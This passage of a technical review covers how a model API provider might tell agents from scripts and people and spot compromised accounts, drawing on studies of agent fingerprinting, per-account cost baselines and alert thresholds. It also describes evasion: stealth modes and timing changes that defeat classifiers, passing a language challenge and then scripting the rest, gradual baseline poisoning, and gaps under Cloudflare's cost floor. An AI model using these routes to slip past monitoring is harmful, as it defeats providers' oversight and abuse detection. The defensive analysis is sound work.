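Zhang and colleagues identified agents from encrypted traffic, without using page events. Their classifier also identified which of five kinds of activity an agent was carrying out, with 94% accuracy, from the number and size of packets in short slices of time. A model provider has close equivalents in token counts and request times, so this is probably the most encouraging of the web results.

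A model provider's situation is very different, though. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's speciality, which made the agents more distinctive than they would be in casual use. All the clients they wanted to recognise were agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method separates agents from people or scripts. They also observed traffic between the user and the agent, whereas a model provider sees the different traffic between the harness and the model. For example, when an agent creates an image with an outside service, the download to the user may never pass through the model API.

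### Unfamiliar agents and imitation

New agents appear constantly, but none of the four experiments that compared agents with people tested a classifier on an agent that was entirely absent from its training data. A three-way classifier would only have to recognise a new agent as an agent, not identify which one it is, and this may well be easier. But these results don't show what the error rate for a new agent would be.

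Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect a model it had not been trained on. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar case above a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For most models the score was above 0.60, which is slightly better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training. When it was left out, the detector did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks. A classifier that identifies familiar clients well may therefore still fail to detect a new one.

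Zhang and colleagues had more success, with a median F1 for the known agents that stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents the classifier had never seen. This is probably because their agents were separate applications with different tools, while Lugoloobi and colleagues' models all worked through the same harness. New clients of a model API will include both new tools from unknown companies and familiar harnesses with new models in them.

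Some clients also try to disguise themselves. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to detect. The stealth mode of Crawl4AI, an open-source tool, put an older browser version in its headers, but a script on the page could still read the real version. It also reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in normal browsers. Browser Use's cloud service normally connected through what looked like home IP addresses. In stealth mode, 98% of its addresses belonged to data centres, and a reputation service had flagged the same share as abusive.

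These disguises weren't consistent across everything the server can check, as a disguise has to be. A model provider could look for similar contradictions. If a client's headers name a particular coding tool, for example, its prompts should open with that tool's template and its context should normally grow as that tool's does. But Fayolle and colleagues tested ready-made disguises that anyone could switch on, so their results give little reassurance about an opponent who studies a particular detector and adapts to it.

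Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a classifier on agents whose behaviour had been altered, before and after retraining it. Random delays between actions made a classifier trained on normal traffic perform much worse, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed traffic, relying more on what the agents did and less on when they did it. When the researchers told agents to follow a standard browsing procedure, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. Retraining requires labelled examples of the disguised traffic, which researchers can generate themselves but a provider can collect only after discovering that the disguise exists.

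A client's behaviour can also change without any attempt to deceive. In *FP-Agent*, Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields without pressing any keys. It switched to keystrokes when one sentence in the prompt asked the agents to type and not paste, which changed one of the most informative features.

Kang and colleagues estimated how hard it would be for an agent to imitate a person, but left testing to future work. They rated TLS the hardest layer to imitate, because an agent would have to alter how its browser opens connections. That ranking doesn't apply to a model API, where a client can get the fingerprint of a common library by using that library.

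### A challenge that requires a language model

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to admit people and keep programs out, but agents have weakened this defence. Two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the test sites, including two kinds of CAPTCHA, when they used the right model. Xu and Li propose a challenge meant to admit agents and keep simple scripts out.

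The service has a private library of story templates with gaps for names and values. For each challenge, it fills a template with randomly chosen names and values to produce a report of several hundred words. It also picks a question and works out the answer from those values. The client receives only the report and the question. In one example, measurements of compounds, enzymes and receptors are scattered through a 624-word laboratory report, and the client has to say which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure. A language model can do this easily, but a simple program has trouble matching each number to the right name.

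Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. The weakest scored 85%. A script that looked for words close to those in the question got 21 out of 100 right, and a script with fixed sentence patterns got four. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens on the challenge, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The service took about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer.

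A correct answer is good evidence that something capable of understanding the report, such as a model or a patient human, took part in answering it. It doesn't show that a model is choosing the client's actions. Xu and Li point out that a client could use a model for the challenge and a script for everything afterwards, and that a malicious agent can pass too. Their definition of an agent's participation also includes a model that only writes a response, so a fixed program that asks a model for one paragraph would qualify, even though the model doesn't decide what the program does next.

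The challenge also depends on keeping its templates secret. Xu and Li's library had 40 templates, and anyone who collected enough challenges could write rules to solve them, so the service would have to keep replacing the templates. It would also need to limit retries, since the better script passed about one time in five. Some honest agents would fail. One model failed two questions about food safety because a safety filter blocked them.

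The challenge has a more basic flaw on a model API, where every client can already call a language model. The small software company's review script could answer the challenge by sending it to the same API that it uses for summaries. The provider also has no obvious place to put the challenge. If it returned a laboratory report when the script expected a summary of a customer review, the nightly job would probably fail.

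### Which results carry over to a model API

A bot-detection method can depend on browsers even if it uses only ordinary server logs. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, which detected 67.7% of bot traffic with a false positive rate of 3% in an evaluation on 4.6 million web requests. It checks whether a visitor requested the favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, and whether the visitor's description of its software follows the conventions of modern browsers. If that description doesn't begin with "Mozilla/5.0", the method labels the visitor a bot. Clients of a model API have no tab in which to show an icon, and an accurate description of their software wouldn't follow browser conventions. The method would correctly label almost all of them as bots, but that wouldn't help tell them apart.

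| Feature | Result on websites | On a model API |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, typing and scrolling | F1 of at least 0.999 on familiar tasks | Absent, unless a customer's application records them and passes them on |
| Screen, fonts and other browser attributes | F1 of 0.82, or accuracy of 93% with headers included | Absent |
| Favicon requests and browser conventions | 68% of bot traffic at a 3% false positive rate | Absent or meaningless |
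| Network address | Accuracy of 60% | Present, but data-centre addresses are normal |
| TLS fingerprint | Accuracy of 45% to 77% | Present, but scripts and agents often share a library |
| HTTP headers | Accuracy of 82% | Present, but with different fields, which the client fills in |
| Request timing | Accuracy of 86% over whole visits | Present, but without the effects of loading a page |
| Packet sizes and timing | F1 of 0.87 for 50 agents | Token counts and request times are close equivalents |
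| Language challenge | Models 96.5% correct, scripts 4% and 21% | Any client can pass by calling a model |

Most of the features with the best scores are ones that an API lacks. Of the rest, request timing looks the most promising, but Kang and colleagues' detailed results are less encouraging than the 86% figure. Timing identified the three crawlers almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 or more, but humans had the lowest score of all ten classes, at 0.54. Timing also needed a long visit to be useful, as the average F1 was only about 0.3 after the first few requests.

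Timing also means something different on a model API. On a website, part of the timing pattern comes from the page, because a browser loads images and scripts in a burst and then pauses while the visitor reads. On an API, the more useful interval runs from the end of an answer to the next request. No website experiment measured that interval directly.

The crawlers would probably also be harder to recognise on a model API. They stood out on Kang and colleagues' site because they used older versions of the web protocol and different networking software from everyone else's browsers. A script and an agent calling a model API may well use the same official library, so Xu and Li's finding about shared TLS fingerprints should apply almost unchanged.

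Scripts on a model API also differ from the bots in the web experiments. Those bots used no language model, so signs of a model at work helped to separate them from agents. Every client of a model API uses a model, so the most plausible signs of an agent are tool calls and a growing context. None of the web experiments tested these signs on an API, so they have no measured error rate.

None of these seven experiments used the logs of a model API. OpenRouter's labels for API keys do come from such traffic, but they have no published error rate. A direct test would need sessions whose client type the customers had confirmed, including many from scripts that call models for ordinary work. It should keep some customers and harnesses entirely out of the training data and report the false positive rate for each type of client.

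The small software company could run a modest version of this test by giving the review script, the chat window and the coding agent separate keys for a few weeks. The keys would supply the correct labels, so the company could hide them from a classifier and measure how often it identified the client correctly from the remaining signals. The company could also test the classifier on a second coding agent that wasn't in its training data, to see whether it recognises agents in general or only the first one.

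## Building a baseline for each account

Suppose the small software company keeps the separate keys for its review script, chat window and coding agent. To notice when one of them behaves abnormally, the company needs a baseline for each. Building a baseline requires deciding what it covers, what to compare new activity with, how far back to look, which statistic to calculate and how to update the result.

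### The unit and the comparison

A baseline can cover a key, a person or an agent, and a detector then scores each new session, hour or day against it. If the unit is too broad, the baseline mixes unrelated activity. According to *User Insights*, Cloudflare's documentation for a tool in its AI gateway, requests without a user identity all fall under a single anonymous identifier. If none of an organisation's requests carry an identity, the whole organisation shares one baseline.

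If the unit is too narrow, it never builds up a history. Claude Code generates a new identifier for every subagent, so a baseline for each identifier would rarely contain more than one job. Exabeam describes a related problem, in which an agent that uses an API key for one system and a service account for another appears as two entities, each with part of the history. Microsoft addresses this by giving each agent its own identity in the company directory. It keeps a baseline for each identity and flags an agent that signs in unusually often or tries to reach unfamiliar resources, though it runs all of these checks offline. A customer of a model API can get much the same result with almost no effort by using a separate key for each job.

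The detector can compare new activity with the account's own past, with similar accounts or with the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes all three comparisons in Sentinel, the company's security monitoring product. Sentinel picks up to 20 peers for each user based on shared security groups and mailing lists. Small groups count for more because their members probably have more in common. IBM's *Defined Peer Group* uses job titles, departments or custom groups. It requires at least two groups of at least five members each, which a small company may not have.

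The best evidence on AI use favours comparing an account with its own past. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed the coding-agent use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. Engineers at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. The engineer's identity accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly tokens, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted and scored the model on the same weeks. For engineers outside the training data, role and team predicted use less well than a plain weekly average did. An engineer's use had a correlation of only 0.13 with the average for the rest of the team.

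A detector that compares engineers' spending with their teammates' would therefore mostly find the heavy users. Cloudflare's dashboard lists "users to review", meaning those who cost at least twice the median. At JetBrains the engineer at the 90th percentile used 4.3 times the median, so more than a tenth of the engineers would be on a similar list just for using agents a lot. Comparing engineers with their peers may still be useful for yes-or-no signals, such as whether someone uses a tool that nobody else on the team has used. The JetBrains study didn't test such signals. A provider can't see job titles, but it could also choose peers by harness and type of work, which it can see.

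### The window and the update rule

Microsoft Sentinel uses a different window for each signal. It looks back 180 days to check whether a user has performed an action before, 90 days for a new country, 30 for a new browser and seven for an unusual burst of operations. This makes sense because it takes a long history to establish that something never happens, while a rate from six months ago may be out of date. Splunk's *Beyond Logs* puts the usual window at 30 to 365 days.

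A week of history is too short a baseline when token use depends on a person's work. At JetBrains, rankings of engineers by weekly token use correlated at about 0.6 when taken one week apart and about 0.4 when taken four weeks apart. Five-week totals were much more reliable, at an estimated 0.87. A nightly script might need only a week or two of history, but a detector with a 30-day window will treat a quarterly job as new every time it runs.

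The window can also account for the time of day. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a detector for users and agents that compares an hour's tool calls with those from the same hour of the day over the previous 60 days. This way, a script that always runs at two in the morning doesn't look unusual for running at night.

Sentinel recompiles its baseline each time it needs one, while Skyhigh Security refreshes its own every two months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*. Frequent updates keep the baseline in line with legitimate growth in usage, but they also add abusive activity to it sooner.

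### Two ways to score a session

The simpler statistic is a quantile ratio:

ratio = cost of the new session ÷ 95th percentile of the account's past session costs

The 95th percentile is the cost that only one in twenty past sessions exceeded. A ratio of 2 means the new session cost twice that much.

The other is a robust z-score:

robust z = (new value − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances between past values and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. One enormous past session hardly changes either median, but it would inflate a mean and standard deviation and so hide the next such session. SecureAuth uses the median and MAD, with default thresholds of 4.5 for a user's daily spending, 3.5 for a user's hourly tool calls and 5 for an agent's.

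Here is how the two statistics would treat a person, a scheduled script and an open-ended agent, with invented session costs.

| | Person | Script | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median session | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| MAD | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.40 |
| 95th percentile | $1.50 | $2.05 | $20.00 |
| Robust z passes 3.5 at | $1.44 | $2.10 | $2.68 |
| Ratio passes 2 at | $3.00 | $4.10 | $40.00 |

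The robust z-score would raise too many alerts for the agent, because it would flag every session over $2.68 when one session in twenty costs more than $20. The formula works best when values spread evenly around the median, but agents' costs have a long tail of expensive sessions. SecureAuth reduces the number of alerts by also requiring a spike in cost or volume to exceed the subject's own 90th percentile, but an account with a long tail could still raise an alert for nearly one value in ten.

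Taking logarithms of the costs first helps more. Suppose an agent's last ten sessions cost $0.30, $0.40, $0.50, $0.60, $0.60, $0.80, $1.20, $2.50, $9 and $40. Another $9 session would have a robust z-score of 16 on the raw costs, but only 3.1 on their logarithms.

The script has the opposite problem. Its costs hardly vary, so a night with 6% more reviews than usual would raise an alert. If more than half of an account's past values are identical, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. This also happens to any account that is idle most of the time, if idle intervals count as zeros. PromptGate's *Anomaly Alerts* describes a gateway that applies the median and MAD to five-minute intervals over seven days, and a small customer might be idle in most of those 2,016 intervals. Setting a minimum MAD avoids dividing by zero, but whoever picks the minimum is then choosing the threshold by hand.

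The quantile ratio handles the agent's long tail better, but it misses any theft that costs less than $40 a session. It is also unreliable when there are few sessions. With 20 in a month, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two most expensive, so a single unusual job can double the threshold. It produces huge ratios for accounts that normally cost a few cents. Because it scores sessions one at a time, it would also miss fifty extra sessions of ordinary size, which a daily total would catch.

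### Cloudflare's rule and its $5 agent

In August 2026, Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026) announced a tool that applies the quantile ratio to every user of its gateway. User Insights flags a session only if it passes both of these tests:

- It costs more than twice the 95th percentile of the user's own sessions over the last 30 days.
- It costs more than the 99th percentile of all sessions in the organisation.

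Lu and colleagues explain the design with a plot of session costs from Cloudflare's own staff and agents, in which the 95th percentile was $20 and the 99th was $200. The second test therefore sets a minimum of $200, so the tool doesn't alert when a session's cost rises by a large ratio but only a few cents. The first test keeps the tool from flagging heavy users' routine expensive sessions.

They justify comparing each account with its own history by giving the example of an agent that always spends $5 per session and then has a $50 session, a tenfold change that a fixed threshold could miss. Their rule would also miss it. The agent's 95th percentile is $5, so the session's ratio of 10 easily passes the first test, but the session fails the second because $50 is less than $200. The agent could spend up to 40 times its usual amount in a session without an alert.

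The user's own history affects the outcome only if its 95th percentile is above $100 a session. Below that, twice the 95th percentile is less than $200, so the rule amounts to a flat limit of $200 a session. This probably describes most of Cloudflare's accounts, since the 95th percentile for all its sessions was $20. All three clients in the table above would have the same limit, despite their very different habits.

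The floor is reasonable for controlling costs, because an unexpected $45 charge isn't worth much of an administrator's time. It is harder to defend for security, because Cloudflare also presents these alerts as an early sign of a compromised credential, and a thief may do a lot of harm with $50 of usage.

Lowering the floor from $200 to $20 would mean more alerts to check. In an organisation with 10,000 sessions a month and the same distribution of costs as Cloudflare, about 100 sessions would cost more than $200 and about 500 more than $20. These are upper limits on the number of alerts, because a session must also exceed twice the user's own 95th percentile, and Lu and colleagues don't report how many do. At ten minutes per alert, the maximum time spent checking would rise from about 17 hours a month to about 83. Many of the extra alerts would come from legitimate work, such as a developer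 spending $30 on a hard bug.

An easier change would be to lower the floor only for accounts with steady costs, such as those whose 95th percentile is less than twice their median. With a $10 floor for them, the $50 session would raise an alert, while the open-ended agent would keep the $200 floor. The drawbacks are a second rule to maintain and a false alarm whenever a steady account takes on new work.

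### Are agents easier to baseline than people?

Lu and colleagues argue that an agent summarising tickets every three hours is "tight and consistent", while a person has irregular hours, varied prompts and long sessions on hard problems. On this view, a deviation that might be noise from a person might be a real signal from an agent. They give no measurements to support this. SecureAuth, by contrast, requires a larger deviation from agents than from users by default before it flags their hourly tool calls, because it says agents "run hotter". Exabeam also warns that two runs of the same agent workflow can involve completely different sequences of actions.

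Several experiments have measured how much an agent's behaviour varies on the same task. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had Claude Code do each of 33 programming tasks ten times on each of two versions of the code. Across ten runs with the same task and code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, and it was more than double in roughly 72% of groups. In an extreme case, ten runs of one task ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens.

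Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. The most expensive run of a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread on all four of its benchmarks when GPT-5.4 repeated the same tasks. So even an agent with one fixed job won't be as regular as a script, but a tenfold jump would still stand out against a typical spread of two or three times.

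A general agent is also harder to baseline because its tasks differ. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the task that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more than the one that used the fewest, and the tasks with the highest use also varied most from run to run. Human experts' ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly, so an administrator couldn't reliably explain a session's high use by asking whether the task had been hard. The JetBrains records show a similar pattern for engineers who direct agents. Four measures of their output, including commits (saved code changes) and lines changed, explained only 13% of the week-to-week variation in an engineer's token use.

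These results suggest that the range of an account's work matters more than whether a person or an agent does it. A ticket summariser should be easier to baseline than a person with varied work, but a coding agent that takes any request may have no stable norm for cost. It may still be consistent in other ways, such as the tools it uses or the systems it contacts. Nearly all the measurements come from coding, and none directly compares a narrow production agent with a person, so the ticket example is plausible but untested.

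### Accounts without a history

Most products wait before they score a new account. Exabeam's baselines usually take about 14 days to mature, though some rules need seven or 28 days. Skyhigh Security raises no anomalies during a new user's first 30 days. Microsoft's detector for implausible travel between sign-ins waits for 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. This seems better because a busy account generates evidence faster.

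New accounts aren't covered while their baselines mature, which matters more on a model API than in an office, where few people stay for less than a month. Someone can open an API account, abuse it and abandon it before then. Many legitimate agents also exist for only a few hours, and Exabeam acknowledges that its baseline rules never cover them.

For short-lived agents, the company can keep a baseline for each type of job. If it starts a new agent for every bug report, it can score each agent as a session of a permanent "fix a bug" account. Somebody has to label the jobs correctly, and a vague label such as "engineering" would recreate the problem of the general agent.

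A new account can borrow a baseline from similar accounts and gradually replace it with its own:

estimate = (n × own 95th percentile + k × group's 95th percentile) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of sessions so far, and k sets how slowly the estimate shifts from the group's figure to the account's own. Suppose k is 20, the account's 95th percentile is $2 and the group's is $20. After five sessions the estimate is $16.40, and after 60 it is $6.50. The drawback is that a new abuser's allowance is nearly as high as the group's. The method also needs a group that resembles the account, and the JetBrains results suggest that grouping accounts by team or job title won't provide one.

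Fixed limits can be applied to accounts with no history. SecureAuth flags a user or agent when its policy blocks ten of their calls in an hour, and flags a user when it blocks their agents' calls to five different tools. A spending cap on new keys is another fixed limit, but it will obstruct an honest customer whose first job is large.

### Drift after a change of model, prompt or harness

A new model became available during the JetBrains study and accounted for 45% of all token spending within two weeks. At the same number of commits, a week spent entirely on the new model used about 45% more tokens than a week without it. Bai and colleagues found a larger difference between models, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using over 1.5 million more tokens per task on average than GPT-5. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature also varied about 2.5-fold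 across harnesses running the same model. A new prompt can change token use too, for example by telling an agent to run every test after each edit.

An increase of 45% wouldn't trigger Cloudflare's first test by itself, but it covers nearly half the gap between the old 95th percentile and the threshold. Other detectors would react at once. For example, SecureAuth flags a user's first use of a model in more than 90 days, so a popular new model could produce an alert for almost everyone who tried it.

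The obvious remedy is to build a new baseline at each declared release. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version for monitors that compare an agent's reasoning with an approved pattern. When the model's version changes, the organisation suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and runs a new validation before restarting the agent. The proposal allows no exceptions for the top two tiers of agents. This avoids comparing the new model with an outdated baseline, but it could leave a whole company without its coding agent whenever a provider updates a model.

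A less disruptive method is to run a fixed set of tasks on both versions and scale the old baseline by the ratio of the results. If the median cost rises from $0.60 to $0.87, the company multiplies its old thresholds by 1.45. It has to pay for both sets of runs and keep the tasks representative. It also has to repeat each task several times, because Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of about 10% on one task may be noise even with ten runs on each side.

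Outcomes can change as well as costs. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of a fixed set of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as escalating a request instead of answering it. If 12 outcomes out of 200 change, drift is 6%, and those 12 requests need inspection. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

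A provider knows when it releases a model, but it may not know when a customer rewrites a prompt or replaces a harness, so it depends on the customer to report these changes. The customer should report them through an administrator's login rather than with the API key, because otherwise anyone with a stolen key could have the baseline reset.

To handle undeclared changes, the detector can divide each account's increase by the typical increase across the organisation that week. This removes a shift that affects every account equally, but early adopters of a new model will still look abnormal.

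### Slow escalation

A rolling baseline can also drift because of abuse. If misuse grows slowly enough, each increase looks acceptable compared with the last, and the baseline rises with it. This is gradual baseline poisoning, which deliberately exploits the weakness that Fauvelle and colleagues called an intrinsic defect of UEBA. For honest accounts, the moving threshold in User Insights is an advantage, as Lu and colleagues say, because alerts then reflect recent behaviour.

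How quickly a baseline shifts depends on the statistic. The 95th percentile rises once more than 5% of the sessions in the window are expensive. For an account with one session a day and a 30-day window, two or three sessions are enough. The median moves to the new level only when about half the sessions are expensive, which would take around two weeks. The robust z-score, which uses the median, therefore resists poisoning better, but it also raises far more false alarms on accounts with a long tail.

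Sumo Logic, another UEBA vendor, recommends a 90-day window and says that a long history reveals gradual escalation that traditional systems miss. A longer window makes the baseline shift more slowly, but someone patient enough can still shift it, and it also takes longer to adapt to legitimate changes in behaviour.

A defender can limit how fast the baseline may rise, say to 10% a week, so that a tenfold increase would take about 24 weeks. But if the alert threshold is twice the baseline, a customer whose legitimate use suddenly tripled would trigger alerts for about five weeks unless somebody approved the change.

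Another option is to keep flagged sessions out of the baseline until a person has reviewed them. Microsoft's report on risky agents gives the reviewer two ways to clear an alert. "Confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while "dismiss risk" closes the alert but still allows similar activity to be flagged. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a thief's session as safe therefore trains the detector to ignore similar activity by the thief. Reviewing also takes time, and it misses increases too small to raise an alert.

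To catch gradual changes, the defender can store an old baseline and compare the account with it every few months. If the median session costs three times as much as it did six months ago, it is worth asking why, even if no single week looked odd. Many of the accounts this check flags will belong to customers who have simply started using agents, so it works best as a routine query to the account's owner.

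## Setting the alert threshold: what UEBA and insider-threat detection have achieved

A detector scores each account's new activity against a baseline, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before an analyst looks at the account. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active accounts, thieves have compromised 100 of them, and the detector flags 80 of the 100 (a recall of 80%). The quality of the alerts then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

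| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 80 | 89% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 in 100 alerts here are false. The table keeps recall at 80% throughout, which makes the lower rates look better than they should. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more thieves.

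The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When harm is rare, about half of the alerts are true if the false positive rate equals recall times the base rate. Here recall is 0.8 and the base rate is 0.0001, so that false positive rate is 0.008%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to computer security. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Recall matters much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%.

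The table covers a single round of scoring. If the provider scores every account daily, a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces about 3,000 false alerts a month, while the number of compromised accounts grows only as fast as thieves steal new keys. Precision over the month could therefore be well below 44%.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per key per day, a customer with 50 keys gets a false alert about once every 20 days. The same detector at the same threshold would give the provider 1,000 a day. If the customer goes years without a theft, nearly all its alerts will be false, but there are few enough to check every one. Still, Axelsson doubted that people would keep checking even a manageable number of alerts, because they learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

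### Working back from the time available for review

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts one analyst's capacity at 12 alerts an hour. In Erbacher's example, a detector scores every packet on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and wrongly flags 0.37% of them. That produces about 443,000 false alerts an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The total is so high partly because each packet is a tiny piece of activity. A provider that scores accounts or sessions instead of single requests has far fewer chances to be wrong.

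A provider can also work backwards from the same figure to set a threshold. Two analysts who each spend five hours a day on alerts can together review 120 a day. If the provider scores 1,000,000 accounts a day, it can flag 120 of them, or 0.012%. It then sets the threshold at the level that only 0.012% of recent scores exceeded.

Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, give this method a mathematical basis. They convert each event to a p-value, which is the chance, according to the detector's model of normal behaviour, of an event at least as unlikely as this one. If the detector flags every event with a p-value of β or less, then:

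expected number of alerts ≤ β × number of events

This holds for any distribution, so a team can use the same β for very different detectors. But if three detectors score every account, their alerts add up, and the team has to divide its budget among them.

The bound assumes that the model of normal behaviour is accurate. Bridges and colleagues controlled the alerts from about 2,500 detectors that scored more than 1.5 million network events in five hours. In a second experiment, they modelled real network traffic with a bell curve and couldn't keep alerts within the bound, which they took as a sign that the model fitted badly. A bell curve is likely to fit agents' costs badly too. On a bell curve, about one value in 4,300 has a z-score above 3.5. For the open-ended agent with the long tail of expensive sessions, more than one session in twenty scored above 3.5, so alerts would arrive over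 200 times as often as planned.

Some signals can't be tuned to fit an alert budget. If a sixth of accounts try a new model in the same week, "first use of a model" flags either all of them or none, depending on the threshold. Such a signal is more useful as one part of a combined score.

Checking alerts can be worth the money even when most are false. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes per alert. Checking all 10,079 alerts in the first row of the table would cost about $50,000, or $630 for each compromised account found, and a thief could easily spend more than that on one key. But the checks would take 840 hours of analyst time for a single round of scoring. Five minutes is also optimistic if the provider keeps no prompts and has to ask the customer what happened.

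A budget limits the number of alerts but doesn't measure how many thefts the detector misses. Estimating the misses requires a test with known attacks, and most published tests have poorly predicted how detectors perform in real use.

### Why anomaly detectors disappoint in practice

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors on their networks after years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors also do more harm than in applications such as book recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. Normal traffic varies enormously, and researchers have little realistic data for testing. Sommer and Paxson called the difference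 between an unusual event and a harmful one the "semantic gap".

*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) gives an example of this gap from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. It describes a detector for programs whose names resemble common Windows tools, a disguise that attackers use. The detector correctly flagged "psping.exe" as resembling "ping.exe", but the alert was useless because "psping.exe" is a popular utility that Azure's own engineers were running.

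Azure's detector for logins from unusual places had a false positive rate of 28%, or 280 million suspicious logins. After the team added rules that recognised company proxies, mobile networks and likely holidays, the rate fell below 0.001%, or fewer than 10,000 logins at the same volume. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report how many real intrusions the rules also removed, so the detector may have started to miss some.

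A model provider could write similar rules for known gateways, scheduled jobs that the customer has declared, and days when a popular harness releases a new version. These rules would probably improve precision more than a better anomaly score would, because they add information about authorisation that the traffic doesn't contain. They would need regular maintenance, because a rule that still excuses a gateway the customer has stopped using could let a thief's traffic go undetected.

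### High scores on synthetic employees

Researchers rarely get access to real insider attacks, so many test their detectors on CERT, a family of synthetic datasets. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes version r4.2, which contains 1,000 invented employees and 32,770,222 activities over 18 months. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities for 70 of the employees. This makes 7% of the workforce malicious, 700 times the base rate in the provider's example.

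The harmless activity in CERT is also too easy to predict. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) call CERT's behaviour rule-based and repetitive. They built an alternative in which language-model agents played the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, holding meetings, writing email and working on files. Existing detectors that averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT averaged 0.83 on the new data, and all of them did much worse when tested on data from a different setting than they were trained on. Even 0.83 is probably optimistic for real use, because attacks make up a fifth of the new dataset's log entries, far more than in real use.

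An F1 score can also hide the false alerts that matter most to a security team. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models as analysts of a simulated company. Some models with identical scores for their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in false positives at the first stage of review. Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces false alerts, but Flynt found that such a rule can't catch a careless employee who leaves a secret in shared code, because that mistake shows up in only one kind of record.

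*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) reports false alerts per day on a subset of CERT r4.2 with 252 users. Simple rules and thresholds produced 79.72 false alerts a day, although the data contains only about 153 daily user records that should be flagged. The paper's own method, which requires several kinds of evidence before raising an alert, produced 6.32. At that rate per user, a company with 100,000 employees would get about 2,500 false alerts a day.

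Kausar and colleagues' method found 81% of the malicious users, and 58% of the users it flagged were malicious. The recall figures suggest that the subset of the CERT dataset they used contains all 70 malicious employees. If so, flagging everybody would have given a precision of 28%, and the method flagged about 23% of the harmless users at some point. At the same rates, if only one user in 10,000 were malicious, about one in 2,800 flagged users would be. The researchers describe CERT as a real enterprise dataset, which it isn't, so their results are even weaker evidence about real organisations than they appear to be.

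### Google's Facade

The most realistic published test comes from Google, which has over 100,000 full-time employees. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. Most behavioural baselines measure volume, but an insider may need to open only one important document. Facade therefore scores each access to a document, database table or internal web service according to whether that kind of employee normally uses that kind of resource.

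Facade represents the resource by the people who used it before, giving more weight to frequent users. It represents the employee by job family, length of employment and colleagues, whom it identifies from meetings, code reviews, shared managers and cost centres. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the anomaly score is the distance between the two lists. Facade doesn't use the resource's contents or what the employee did with it.

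Google didn't have enough real attacks to train on. Instead, the training process treats a year of ordinary accesses as normal and creates artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's action with another employee's context. Kantchelian and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained this way ranks events by lift:

lift = P(action and context) ÷ (P(action) × P(context))

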